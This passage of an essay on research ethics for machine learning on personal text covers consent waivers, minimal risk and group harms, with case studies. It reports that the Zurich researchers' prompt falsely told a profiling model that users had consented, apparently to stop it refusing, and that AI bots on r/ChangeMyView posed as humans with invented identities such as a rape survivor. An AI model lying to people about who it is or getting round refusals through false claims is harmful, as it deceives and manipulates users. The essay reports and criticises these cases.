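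Opting out may not have the effect that patients expect. One of England's two opt-outs stops a GP practice from passing on a patient's records for purposes other than care, and it kept those records out of the pandemic dataset. The other, the national data opt-out, covers health data more widely, but NHS England didn't apply it to the pandemic data. medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate in an emergency, but objects to extending the exception to a project that, in its view, had little to do with the emergency. Under HIPAA, patients have no general right to keep their de-identified records out of research.

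When a patient opts out, a hospital can exclude their records from its next dataset, but removing their influence from a model that has already been trained usually means training it again. Only the patient can opt out, so a son whose worries about his mother are recorded in her notes has no say in whether a model is trained on them.

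## Minimal risk, consent and its waiver

Ethics boards can waive the requirement for consent, so researchers often train models on the notes of patients who never agreed to it. Under the Common Rule, a board can also waive consent for other private text that isn't exempt, such as messages from a closed support group, but only if the study presents no more than minimal risk.

### How much risk is minimal

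The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) defines research as minimal risk if the "probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort anticipated in the research" don't exceed what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Because both count, a board can't dismiss a harm merely because it is unlikely. A questionnaire that bores every participant is minimal risk because the discomfort is slight, but a dataset that gives each writer a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a job is harder to classify.

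The definition of minimal risk doesn't specify whose daily life is the standard. Some members of a depression forum, for example, already live with considerable distress and stigma. If their lives were the standard, researchers could expose them to more risk than other people, which would conflict with the Belmont Report's principle of justice. Using an average healthy person's life avoids this, as long as the board still considers how the study would affect the forum's members.

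SACHRP expected boards to treat AI studies of existing data as minimal risk because collecting and using data is now "a ubiquitous reality of everyday life". The forecast is probably right, but the argument for it is weak. The definition of minimal risk compares harms, not activities. Websites collect data about people every day, but employers don't ordinarily learn from a dataset that someone is depressed. The argument would also let researchers do more without consent each time companies introduced a new kind of tracking. SACHRP was describing how boards would read the current rule, and it thought this reading left them little to check beyond privacy and the fair selection of subjects.

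Whether a study poses minimal risk depends more on how the team stores and releases data than on how common that kind of data collection is. Suppose the hypothetical depression team trained a yes-or-no classifier on a closed group's messages, kept them on a secure server and deleted them afterwards. A board could reasonably call that minimal risk. If the team released the messages, the board should hesitate to do so, because a member's relative could search them for a familiar story.

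### When asking is impracticable

Minimal risk is only one of the conditions for a waiver. Under section 46.116(f)(3), a board must find that:

1. the study poses minimal risk at most
2. the researchers couldn't practicably carry it out without the waiver
3. if it uses identifiable private information, they couldn't practicably do it with the information in a non-identifiable form
4. the waiver won't harm the subjects' rights and welfare
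5. whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive relevant information afterwards

A board can also alter consent instead of waiving it, for example by letting a team withhold the purpose of an experiment until the end. The 2017 revision added the condition about non-identifiable data, which is missing from the older list in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025). This condition may be the most useful of the five for machine learning, since a team seldom needs names to build a model that detects depression, and a board can tell the team to have them removed first.

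The rule doesn't define "practicably", and people disagree about whether the size of a dataset is enough to meet this standard. SACHRP expected boards to grant waivers because teams couldn't practicably do AI research without them. On this view, a team with posts from hundreds of thousands of people needn't ask any of them for consent, because it couldn't reach them all.

The wording of the rule supports a stricter view. The *research* must be impracticable without the waiver, so the inconvenience of asking for consent isn't enough. The team chose how much data to collect, and if text from 5,000 consenting writers would answer its question as well as text from 200,000 who never heard of the study, it doesn't need the larger sample. If a large sample justified a waiver, a team could avoid asking for consent by scraping more data.

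Reaching people is also easier than it used to be. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) emailed 4.97 million American voters to recruit for a study of chatbot persuasion, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Only 4,423, or about one in 1,100, completed the first survey and enrolled. At that rate, a forum with 200,000 writers would yield fewer than 180 participants. Letting researchers use old posts takes much less effort than the study's 12 weeks of tasks and surveys, so more people would probably agree to it.

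The volunteers also differed from the people invited. Democrats made up 43.1% of those invited and 51.5% of those who entered the experiment, and the share who had voted in 2022 was 45.5% in the first group and 61.0% in the second. This kind of distortion, which was far worse in Canada's stroke registry, is a better reason for a waiver than size alone. A board can ask a team what it would lose by using data only from people who agree. A team adapting an existing model may need a few thousand labelled posts and lose little, while a team measuring how common suicidal thoughts are on a forum could get a wrong estimate.

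### What counts as agreement

Consent is ordinarily study-specific. Before a study starts, the researchers tell a participant, such as a forum member, what they plan to do and what could go wrong, and the participant agrees to take part.

Broad consent is advance agreement to a range of later studies. If someone refuses it, a board can't afterwards waive consent for that person. This gives hospitals a perverse reason not to ask, because they can still seek a waiver to use the records of patients they never asked.

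Accepting a platform's terms is an agreement with a company about using its website. Few people would see it as a decision to join a study, and some ethics committees wouldn't either. The University of Zurich's guidance for ethics applicants in its arts and social sciences faculty, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät*, allows people to consent online by clicking a statement, but doesn't count simply continuing with the study as consent.

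Debriefing means telling people after a study what happened and why. If they can then withdraw their data, they regain some control, though they can't undo the experience. Sen and colleagues note that debriefing has practical limits in large or anonymous online studies. People abandon accounts, and researchers may have no other way to contact them.

Permission from a community comes from someone responsible for a shared space, such as a head teacher or a forum's moderators. The Common Rule doesn't generally require it. Such permission can't replace individual consent, because a moderator has no authority to accept risks on behalf of thousands of strangers. It can also protect the wrong people, since moderators who silence critics would have a strong motive to refuse a study of how they run the forum. Requiring moderators' permission is therefore too strict for research that only reads public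 posts.

Even then, ignoring a community can harm both its members and the research. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper based on Reddit posts. The researchers had ethical approval, but they retracted the paper after extensive complaints, and the lead author, Minna Lyons, apologised for the distress it had caused the community.

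### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Almost 4 million people belong to r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A member whose mind changes awards the successful commenter a "delta". The forum bans undisclosed AI comments.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers who identified themselves as being from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,500 AI-written comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView through accounts that posed as ordinary users. Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the experiment. In the "generic" version, language models were given only the post they were answering. In the "personalization" version, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their latest posts and comments. In the "community aligned"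 version, the team used a model trained further on comments that had already won deltas, which users award to comments that change their view.

For each post, the software produced 16 replies and chose one through a knockout tournament judged by a language model. An account posted the winner after a delay, usually about 15 minutes. The researchers said one of them had checked every comment for harmful or unethical content.

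According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers' instructions told the profiling model that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so ethics and privacy were not a concern. None of the users had agreed to this. The researchers presumably included the false claim to stop the model from refusing.

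Some comments were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examined 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission, and found that 42.9% contained a first-person claim to some identity or experience. A language model did the labelling, and the category includes claims as mild as working in tech, but all of the claims were false because the people described did not exist.

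The draft reports that members gave deltas to 18% of the personalised comments, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of the community-aligned ones. Human comments earned deltas 3% of the time. The team had answered 1,061 posts but dropped those that users later deleted, which left 478. Profiling people made almost no difference, and the gap between 18% and 17% could easily be chance.

### What the ethics committee could do

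In April 2024, the researchers submitted the project to the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. It was one of four planned studies and the only one with AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

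The researchers went ahead without telling participants and broke the forum's rules. Yet they wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study, and they later cited an approval number in a message to the moderators. The university told 404 Media that the committee's assessments are recommendations without legal force, and that researchers are responsible for their own projects.

A Swiss cantonal ethics committee can stop a study only if the study falls under the Human Research Act. According to the faculty's guidance, the Act covers research on disease and on the structure and function of the body. Studies that collect only behavioural data usually fall outside it, so an experiment on whether strangers change their minds would normally go to a committee that can only advise.

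According to the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the post in which the moderators revealed the experiment, the researchers also switched from the "values based arguments" they had proposed to personalised and fine-tuned ones without going back to the committee. The researchers cited a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply before it has settled the details of each study. The committee may therefore never have reviewed the profiling of individual users, one of the most objectionable parts of the project.

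### The defence and the complaint

The researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. They argued that the setting was ethical because members of this forum ask for arguments against their views, and that telling members about the AI would have made the study impossible. They apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments, but thought the subject important enough to justify it "even if it meant disobeying the rules". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, they later responded to criticism by saying that none of the comments had argued for harmful positions.

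Their draft makes a more scientific case. Earlier experiments on AI persuasion mostly used paid participants who knew that researchers were watching them, and such people may not behave as they would at home. Anyone planning to manipulate an election with bots won't ask permission, so the public has an interest in knowing how well it would work. The draft also says that no member ever raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments, which is disturbing if true. (Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms.)

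The moderators replied that people had come to the forum to talk to other people. They said they would have refused permission, and they didn't accept that a gap in the literature justified experimenting on members who hadn't consented. They asked the university to investigate its approval process, apologise publicly, advise against publication and require moderators' permission for future studies that interact with users. They argued that publication would reward the researchers and encourage others to treat forums the same way.

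The defence is strongest for the persuasion itself, which members had invited, but it fails for the invented personal histories. Someone who asks for counterarguments hasn't asked for fake testimony, and a reader gives weight to a survivor's account because the writer lived through it. The researchers personally checked every comment, which makes this worse, since they evidently read the invented rape survivor's story and allowed it to be posted.

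### The aftermath

The committee's chair told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that the committee had no legal power to prevent publication. The university at first defended the work, writing that the project "yields important insights", that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

This position changed soon after the moderators went public on 26 April 2025. Within days, Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The university then said that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. They took the draft offline and issued a "full and deeply felt apology".

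It remains unclear who was responsible for the experiment. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, and that none of its researchers or students worked on the project while it ran. This account is hard to reconcile with the formal warning to the principal investigator, unless that was someone else or the university was reprimanding a former employee. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but first had to determine whether to investigate the university or individuals. No findings from the university's inquiry and no lawsuit by Reddit appear to have become public.

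The committee promised stricter review and said it would coordinate with online communities before experiments. The faculty's September 2025 guidance to applicants contains nothing about online communities, platform rules or moderators. The committee may have changed what it does in meetings, but applicants couldn't learn that from the guidance.

The University of Zurich still accepts group applications, which can cover up to four years of work. Researchers may change their plans without reapplying unless the change turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes", and they decide for themselves whether it does. A team could again replace general arguments with personalised ones without telling anyone, as long as it believed its checklist answers were still correct.

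The guidance is firmer about deception. Researchers must explain any deception as soon as they finish collecting data. If they collected the data covertly, they also need each person's written consent to use it. In the r/ChangeMyView experiment, applying the consent rule strictly would have excluded data from everyone who didn't reply to a consent request.

### Applying Samia Hurst's tests

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explained in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons) what a committee should check before it lets researchers work without consent. Her criteria resemble the American conditions for a waiver but also include community permission.

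Hurst would first ask whether people face the same kind of risk in daily life. In Hurst's view, the fake trauma therapist probably disqualified the study because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. This reason is open to doubt, since people often tell strangers on Reddit about terrible experiences, and some of the stories are surely invented. But software that makes up abuse to win an argument, possibly with someone who has suffered it, adds a risk that forum users don't ordinarily face.

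In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Casey Fiesler, who ran the survey of Twitter users, rejected the "low risk" label and pointed to members' reactions as evidence of harm. Nobody seems to have measured the harm, so the university was guessing when it said the risks were minimal.

A committee should also be satisfied that no other method could answer the research question. Whether another method could do so depends heavily on how narrowly the researchers state the question. Only a covert experiment can show whether people on a live forum give deltas to bots they take for humans. Broader questions about AI persuasion can be studied in other ways. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) lists surveys, simulations, browser extensions that change what a volunteer sees, and experiments on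 open networks such as Bluesky. Each gives up some realism or control. The Zurich team could also have asked the moderators for permission to announce that AI accounts would take part at some point in the coming months. Members would have been warier, but the study might still have worked.

The knowledge gained must also justify waiving consent. How easily bots can persuade people is an important question, and a sixfold advantage over human commenters would be a striking result. But a delta shows only that someone acknowledged a change of mind at the time, and more than half the posts had dropped out of the analysis. Dominique Sprumont, who heads the research ethics committee of the canton of Vaud, called the project's scientific quality "more than dubious". The profiling is hard to defend in hindsight, because it invaded people's privacy and improved the results by only about one percentage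 point. The researchers couldn't have known beforehand how small the gain would be, but they could have tested profiling on volunteers first.

The study clearly failed the debriefing test. Hurst would require researchers to tell participants as soon as possible and let them remove their data. The Zurich researchers told the moderators about the experiment, and members learned of it from the moderators' post more than a month later. By then the team had analysed the members' responses.

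The experiment also lacked the community's permission. Hurst compares moderators to the administrators of a school, where no researcher would start a study without asking. Hurst said a committee should have required the moderators' authorisation and a debriefing, but admitted that a reviewer might not have foreseen the fake personas of a therapist and an abuse victim. That is a reason not to judge the committee too harshly. Following its advice to obey the platform's rules would have prevented the experiment without anyone having to foresee the personas.

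### Three nearby cases

OpenAI had already used posts from the same forum to test how persuasive its models were. It worked from a downloaded copy, and it has an agreement with Reddit to train models on the site's content. The members who wrote the posts had agreed to this only by accepting Reddit's terms. The moderators still considered OpenAI's work the more ethical design because no bot had argued with anyone, so the lack of individual consent can't have been their whole objection. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers, but distinguished "simply observing data" from manipulating members.

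Consent mattered in the study by Velez and colleagues, published in November 2026. The researchers built their own chatbot service, and 3,160 people who had signed up took part in the experiment. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue against the user's views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, but they did not know which chatbots had the instructions or what the topic was.

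Yale and Columbia both deemed this study exempt. Velez and colleagues don't name the exemption in their ethics statement. It may be the Common Rule's category for benign behavioural interventions, which allows deception only if people agree beforehand that they may be unaware of the study's purpose or misled about it. However, that category is limited to interventions that are "brief in duration", and eight weeks is hard to describe as brief. The ethics statement also doesn't mention a debriefing, which would have been easy because the team had every participant's email address.

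The covert arguments moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that participants' awareness of the study could have affected the results. Even so, their experiment undermines the claim that covert persuasion can't be studied with consent. It doesn't entirely replace the Zurich experiment, in which bots pretended to be people. Participants in the Velez study always knew they were talking to a machine, and no study that obtains consent can fully reproduce the Zurich deception.

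Jaidka and Ahmed's June 2026 reanalysis involved no new contact with anyone. They treated it as exempt from review because the comments were public, came from software and contained no information that identified a person. Their reasoning is mostly convincing. Bots have no privacy, and the moderators had released the archive themselves. Publishing a study of the bots' tactics also doesn't reward the original researchers in the way the moderators had feared.

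The comments are also partly about people, since the bots were answering real users and had profiled some of them first. Jaidka and Ahmed found references to a social identity in 46.1% of the comments. Most of the examples they print concern broad groups such as teenagers or American tourists, but one refers to the politics of the user the bot was answering. If the dataset keeps the links between comments and threads, a reader could trace such a remark to a username. An ethics board would probably still have approved the study, perhaps after asking for those links to be removed.

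## Harms to groups and to people outside the dataset

Consent and debriefing protect the people whose data a team uses. A study can also harm people who aren't in the data, or who appear in it only because someone else mentioned them. Under the Common Rule, ethics boards exclude much of this harm from their review.

The hypothetical depression study could hurt people in four ways.

| Who suffers | Example | Position under the Common Rule |
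|---|---|---|
| A subject | An employer traces a released message to the woman who wrote it and dismisses her | A board weighs the risk, if the study needs review |
| A bystander | A note about a patient's drinking names her son Tom, the baker | Unclear, because Tom may or may not count as a subject |
| A group | The team reports high rates of depression among nurses, and employers grow wary of all nurses | Boards can read the rule either way |
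| Society, through misuse of the model | An insurer runs the model on applicants' posts and rejects the people it flags | Boards leave this out |

Francis and Francis (2017) say that people outside a health dataset might be regarded as "indirect subjects" of research that reuses it. Asking the original patients for permission does not protect these people.

Whether Tom is a human subject depends on how a board reads the definition. If the team can tell who he is, it holds identifiable private information about him as well as about his mother. That seems to make him a subject too, at least on SACHRP's view that boards shouldn't ask whom such information is "about". But SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) describes people accidentally recorded by a researcher's device as non-subjects.

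### The long-range-effects clause

Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR Subtitle A* (2020), a board must find that a study's risks to subjects are reasonable given any benefits to them and the importance of the expected knowledge before approving it. The board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge," such as the effect of research on public policy, among those risks.

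The clause came from the commission that wrote the Belmont Report. Before HHS (1981) put it into the final regulations, a few commenters called it unclear and asked the department to delete it, while a few others supported it. HHS kept it and explained that boards should consider only what may result from "the conduct of the research". It didn't specify when an effect becomes long-range.

People have since read the clause in at least three ways. The philosopher Daniel Hausman reads it most widely. His *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007) separates process-related risks, which arise while researchers carry out a study, from outcome-related risks, which arise from what they find. A vaccine volunteer who infects a relative is an example of the first, and a genetic finding that stigmatises a family is an example of the second. Hausman thinks the clause lets boards ignore every outcome-related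 risk, even to the subjects. A study of stored text poses hardly any process-related risk, so on this reading a board would ignore most of the harm the study could do to a group.

SACHRP wrote in its October 2022 opinion on AI that most boards would read the clause as ruling out protection against group harms from profiling or reinforcing existing bias. The committee cited no survey to support this judgement.

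The committee itself had defended a narrower reading in March of that year. It used "causal proximity", meaning how directly a harm follows from the research, to decide which harms a board should consider. One of its examples is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with a juvenile record. On this reading, a board should consider that the results could stigmatise any family with such a teenager, because the stigma follows directly from the research. The board should ignore the possibility that the results might lead officials to put these families under surveillance, because that depends on later decisions by other people.

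The line between harms that are too remote to consider and those that are not is hard to draw consistently, even in SACHRP's own examples. The committee says it would be too remote a harm if insurers refused life cover to families after a study of adolescent suicides. But it lists insurance discrimination among the harms that a dementia-gene study could do to subjects' relatives. Both harms depend on an insurer reading the results and acting on them.

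Even so, the narrow reading fits the wording fairly well. A neighbour who hears about a finding and thinks less of a family isn't "applying knowledge" as a legislature does. The greater obstacle is that the approval criteria mention only risks to subjects. Whatever the clause means, a board can therefore disregard stigma that falls on anyone else, though SACHRP found no wording that forbids a board to consider it. OHRP, the federal office in charge, has done little to settle the matter. The opening session of its 2021 workshop on third parties left out people "whose risks arise from the knowledge gained through the research".

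### SACHRP's asymmetry argument

SACHRP's objection in the AI opinion is that boards count benefits and harms differently. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Benefits to society count in a study's favour, because a board weighs the importance of the knowledge as well as any benefit to subjects.
2. Harms to society don't count against it, because a board weighs only risks to subjects and must ignore long-range effects.
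3. Research that can benefit everyone can also harm everyone.
4. The most important harms of AI research fall on groups, not individuals.
5. Regulated research is a public enterprise, so its review should balance public as well as private interests.

Boards therefore count a study's benefits to people outside it but not its risks to them, and AI research gains from this omission. SACHRP found the same imbalance in the rules for consent forms, which must describe foreseeable risks "to the subject" but benefits "to the subject or to others".

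Hausman challenges the first premise. He reads the rule as requiring boards to weigh the *importance* of knowledge, not its benefits, and dangerous knowledge can be very important. On this reading, boards don't count society's gains, so they have no reason to count its losses. But important knowledge doesn't seem to justify exposing anyone to risk unless people expect some good from it, and the consent rules explicitly mention benefits to others.

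The fourth premise is a claim about the field that SACHRP didn't try to test. It is plausible for a yes-or-no depression classifier, because the classifier can't reveal a forum member's post but an insurer could run it on millions of strangers. It is less plausible for a released file of posts, which puts the writers themselves at risk.

A board could also remove the imbalance by counting neither benefits nor harms to society. That would make most data research impossible to justify, because the people in a dataset rarely benefit from the study, which leaves nothing to outweigh even a small risk to them. Anyone who wants such research to go ahead has to count social benefits, and then has to explain why social harms shouldn't count too.

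### What the committee recommended

In March 2022, SACHRP advised boards to identify and minimise risks to non-subjects. It said boards should look only at risks greater than those of daily life, and should consider how likely, serious, foreseeable and direct each one is. Boards should be able to rely on another committee, such as a biosafety committee, where it has the expertise. SACHRP acknowledged the worry about "mission creep" but didn't accept it as a reason to ignore people outside a study, especially those who can't protect themselves because they don't know they are at risk.

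In its October recommendations, SACHRP put less of the work on boards. It asked the health secretary to set up forums on the interests of groups that AI research predictably affects. Formal guidance would follow, so that HHS would weigh benefits and harms to those groups when deciding which AI projects to fund. The committee feared that if each institution made its own arrangements, better-protected groups would benefit at the expense of the rest.

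It is sensible to ask about group harms at the funding stage, because the approval criteria apply only to studies that need a board's approval. Deleting the long-range-effects clause would not affect an exempt study of public posts or a model trained on de-identified notes. SACHRP had conceded in March that such work can harm groups without any board reviewing it, and left the problem to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors.

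The clause is still in the rule. In *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research*, Chapman, Quinn and Natri (2025) want boards to consider group harm systematically and researchers to tell participants about it. They also think the criteria for waiving consent should be reconsidered. The article drew 15 published commentaries, and Chapman and co-authors replied in *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025). Solutions have so far been hard to find.

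### Predicting sexual orientation from photographs

In 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that software could predict from a photograph whether someone was gay or straight. They used 35,326 images from public profiles on an American dating site. Existing face-recognition software turned each face into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained a simple statistical model to link the numbers to the orientation people had given.

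The model picked out the gay man 81% of the time when shown one gay and one straight man. It was right 74% of the time for women. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women, and guessing would give 50%. With five photographs of each person, the model's accuracy was 91% for men and 83% for women.

These figures make the model sound better at finding gay people in a crowd than it is. In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay, with five photographs of each. Of the 100 men the model rates most likely to be gay, 47 are gay and 53 are straight. Of the top ten, nine are gay. A hostile police force that used the list of 100 would pursue more straight men than gay men, and all of them could be men who had never used the dating site.

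Wang and Kosinski say Stanford's board approved the research and gave them permission to post their anonymised data. After the public outcry, the American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, checked the paperwork for the research approval, and KQED reported that the paper passed. None of this shows whether the board discussed gay people who weren't in the dataset, and under the clause it had good reason not to. The PERVADE team, which studies the ethics of pervasive data, argued that data scientists misunderstand the purpose of these boards when they cite approval as proof that their methods are ethical.

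Critics of the "gaydar" study objected to both its potential harm and its science. One quoted in NBC News' *Controversial AI 'Gaydar' Study Spawns Backlash, Ethical Debate* said the "reckless findings" could become a weapon against both gay people and straight people wrongly outed as gay. AlterNet (2017) reported that LGBT groups objected that the researchers had studied only dating photographs and hadn't tested a diverse pool. The researchers acknowledged these limits and said they couldn't find enough non-white gay people. Sandelson (2018) objected to the assumption that sexual orientation is fixed.

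Others doubted that the model had found anything in the face itself. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* disputes the claim that the main differences lie in facial structure. In a reanalysis that Privacy International summarises, answers to a handful of yes-or-no questions about how people present themselves predicted orientation almost as well as the software. Kosinski and Wang reply that the outline of the face alone gave over 70% accuracy for men and over 60% for women. They add that grooming can expose people too, since many grooming choices are unconscious.

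That reply works for the danger of being outed, which is the same whether a jaw or a haircut reveals that someone is gay, but it doesn't work for stigma. Once newspapers print a claim that gay people have different faces, it affects every gay person, including those whom no software ever examines. On SACHRP's narrow reading, a board could have considered that harm, but it would still have had to ignore any later use of the method by a government.

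*A Word from the Coauthor about a Recent Peer-Reviewed Study* (Kosinski, 2017) presents the paper as an urgent warning about technology that companies and governments already used. The authors' note stresses that they built no new tool and that the public deserved to know what existing tools could do. It also points out that Facebook stopped showing users' "Likes" publicly by default within weeks of an earlier warning by Kosinski, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the warning caused the change.

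The two sides agreed that people could use such software to persecute gay people, but they disagreed about whether publishing made this more or less likely, and neither had much evidence. A board would have had no better way to settle the question, but it could have asked the researchers to talk to LGBT groups before the press contacted them.

### The Havasupai samples

By 1989, diabetes was spreading among the Havasupai, who live in the Grand Canyon. Members of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, for help, and he brought in the geneticist Therese Markow. Between 1990 and 1994, researchers took blood from about 400 people, according to *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*. The consent form covered "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but the people who gave blood understood that the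 study was about diabetes.

The researchers didn't find the genetic link they were looking for. They and others then used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migrations. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out at a dissertation presentation in 2003. The tribe sued in 2004, and in April 2010 it won a settlement that included money and the return of the samples.

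Accounts of the case differ on important details. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* reports about 100 donors in 1990 and about 130 later. It says that the researchers sought no written consent and that the tribal council had authorised only the diabetes work. According to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*, the university's board had approved research on schizophrenia as well as diabetes, but participants said nobody had made this clear to them.

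Much of what went wrong was a failure of consent, which boards already had the power to address, so the case is weaker evidence against the long-range-effects clause than it may seem. But better consent procedures would have solved only part of the problem. Mental illness carried a heavy stigma among the Havasupai, and a finding about schizophrenia or inbreeding concerns the whole tribe, including members who refused to give blood. Research on migration can also contradict a people's own account of where they came from.

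Removing names wouldn't have helped either. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that samples without names can still lead to stigma if they keep the name of the group. The same is true of text. If the depression team replaced every username with a number but named the forum in its paper, any claim about the forum's members would still reflect on all of them.

These harms came directly from the questions the researchers asked and the results they published, not from a new law or a change in policy, so a board that used SACHRP's test could have considered them. SACHRP also noted that tribes are sovereign and can adapt the Common Rule for their own communities, but many other groups that feel as strongly about their shared values lack that power.

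### The case for leaving the clause alone

Hausman argues that IRBs are the wrong bodies to protect third parties, though he doesn't deny that research can injure them. He gives several reasons that apply with some force to machine learning.

A review board belongs to one institution and has no formal way to coordinate its decisions with other boards. It can't represent everyone a finding might help or hurt, and it can't develop a consistent policy on which knowledge is too dangerous. Whether a study has human subjects is also a poor guide to how dangerous its results are. A surveillance model trained on computer-generated faces might do as much damage as one trained on real photographs, but only the second could come before a board. Hausman adds that people at risk should have a say in the rules, which requires representative institutions rather than a committee of professors and local volunteers.

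Boards would also have to predict what society will do with a result. *Beyond Research Ethics* notes that board members' knowledge is partial and that some consequences are impossible to know in advance. It can even be unclear whether a result will help or harm a group. Kosinski told reporters that the photograph study supported gay rights, because it suggested that people are born gay and can't be made to change. Sandelson saw the idea that orientation is fixed as a political assumption that needed challenging. A board would have had to take a side in this disagreement to decide whether the finding would harm gay people.

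One objection to letting boards reject research because its results might hurt a group is that this would threaten academic freedom. Nearly any finding about people is bad news for some group, such as the landlords in a study of housing discrimination. Boards could therefore suppress the findings that powerful groups want hidden, before anyone knew what those findings were.

Researchers raised similar fears when HHS wrote the 1981 rules. Some argued that requiring review of research without federal funding would violate the First Amendment by restraining scholars in advance. Others said that letting boards judge scientific methods could subvert academic freedom. HHS dropped both proposals, though partly for other reasons. The commenters weren't discussing long-range effects, but a board has much more power over research if it can decide which conclusions are acceptable for society than if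 it only criticises a sampling plan.

### Review without a veto

SACHRP's answer to the objection about mission creep is weak, because it shows that some boards already consider outsiders but not that they do it well. The objection about prediction has a better answer. Boards already make predictions when they judge the importance of the knowledge a study may produce, and some group harms are easy to foresee without a theory of social change. For example, a board could guess that a small tribe might object to a published study of its inbreeding.

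The objections about prediction, censorship and democratic standing make a very strong case against a veto. A committee that can't tell whether a paper will protect gay people or endanger them shouldn't be able to stop it. But a committee needs much less knowledge and authority to ask a question than to forbid a study. It could ask whether the team needs to name the community, whether anyone from that community has seen the plan, and who will be able to download the model.

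An Australian genomics expert quoted in *Empowering human research ethics committees to review genomics applications* thinks researchers should include a plan for dealing with group harms in their ethics applications. The expert says that Australian applications already have to address the concerns of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Such a plan doesn't require the board to decide whether the findings would be good for society.

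Hausman describes a case at his own university that supports the same conclusion. Doctors wanted to transplant a monkey's liver into a dying patient, and the board worried that the operation might introduce a new disease into humans. It based its decision only on the patient's interests, but not until it heard that someone had alerted other parties to the wider risk. The danger in that case was physical and came from the procedure, but a board could similarly refer a worrying model to another body.

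Even under a softer review, researchers who need a board's signature may treat every suggestion as an order, and a board can end a project by asking questions until the grant runs out. The advice on group harm would have to be separate from approval, so that a team could answer it in writing and go ahead. Some teams would then ignore good advice, as the Zurich researchers did.

Hausman's point about human subjects is the one objection that still holds if boards only ask questions about group harms and don't veto studies. Boards would spend time on the group harms of the few data studies they see and miss the rest. This is a reason to ask the questions elsewhere, such as at the funding stage, which SACHRP suggested and Stanford's Ethics and Society Review uses. *Beyond Individual Responsibility* (2025), a commentary on Chapman and colleagues, goes further and argues that group harms need structural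 solutions.

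## Who falls outside a board's authority, and the checks that conferences add

An ethics board can consider group harm only in studies submitted to it. Much research on human-generated data never has to be submitted, because whether the Common Rule applies depends on who funds or conducts a study, not on how much harm it could do.

### Who has to follow the Common Rule

The Common Rule covers research on human subjects that a participating federal agency conducts or supports. Before a university starts a non-exempt study with HHS money, it must hold a Federalwide Assurance, which is a written commitment to follow the rule, and it must certify that a board has approved the work. HHS lets the university use another institution's board or an independent one.

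Many universities also review research without federal funding, and each decides which studies to include. Duke University Health System's *Research Subject to the DUHS HRPP* (2026), for example, covers research that uses Duke's non-public information to identify or contact people. Duke makes exceptions, such as for studies that an outside board reviews under a formal agreement.

Companies that pay for their own research generally don't have to follow the Common Rule, though the Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. Independent researchers who spend their own money don't have to follow the Common Rule either, but they can pay a commercial board to review their work.

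Suppose the team in the hypothetical depression study left its university, founded a privately funded company and trained the same model on messages from a closed support group. The group's members would face the same risks as before, but no board would have to review the study.

### When a university is "engaged"

When a university works with a company, the university's duties under the rule depend on whether it is "engaged" in the research. Under 2008 HHS guidance, a university is engaged if, for the purposes of the research, its employees or agents get data by interacting with people or intervening in their surroundings, get identifiable private information about them, or get their consent. Agents can include students, contractors and volunteers. A university that receives an HHS award directly for the study is also engaged, even if others do all the work with subjects.

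The table applies the guidance to a professor who helps a company study its users' chatbot conversations. It assumes that the study isn't exempt.

| What the professor does | Is the university engaged? |
|---|---|
| Receives only averages and totals | No |
| Helps to design the study, while company staff run it and keep the data | Probably not |
| Labels transcripts that identify the users | Yes |
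| Runs software on those transcripts on the company's servers | Yes |
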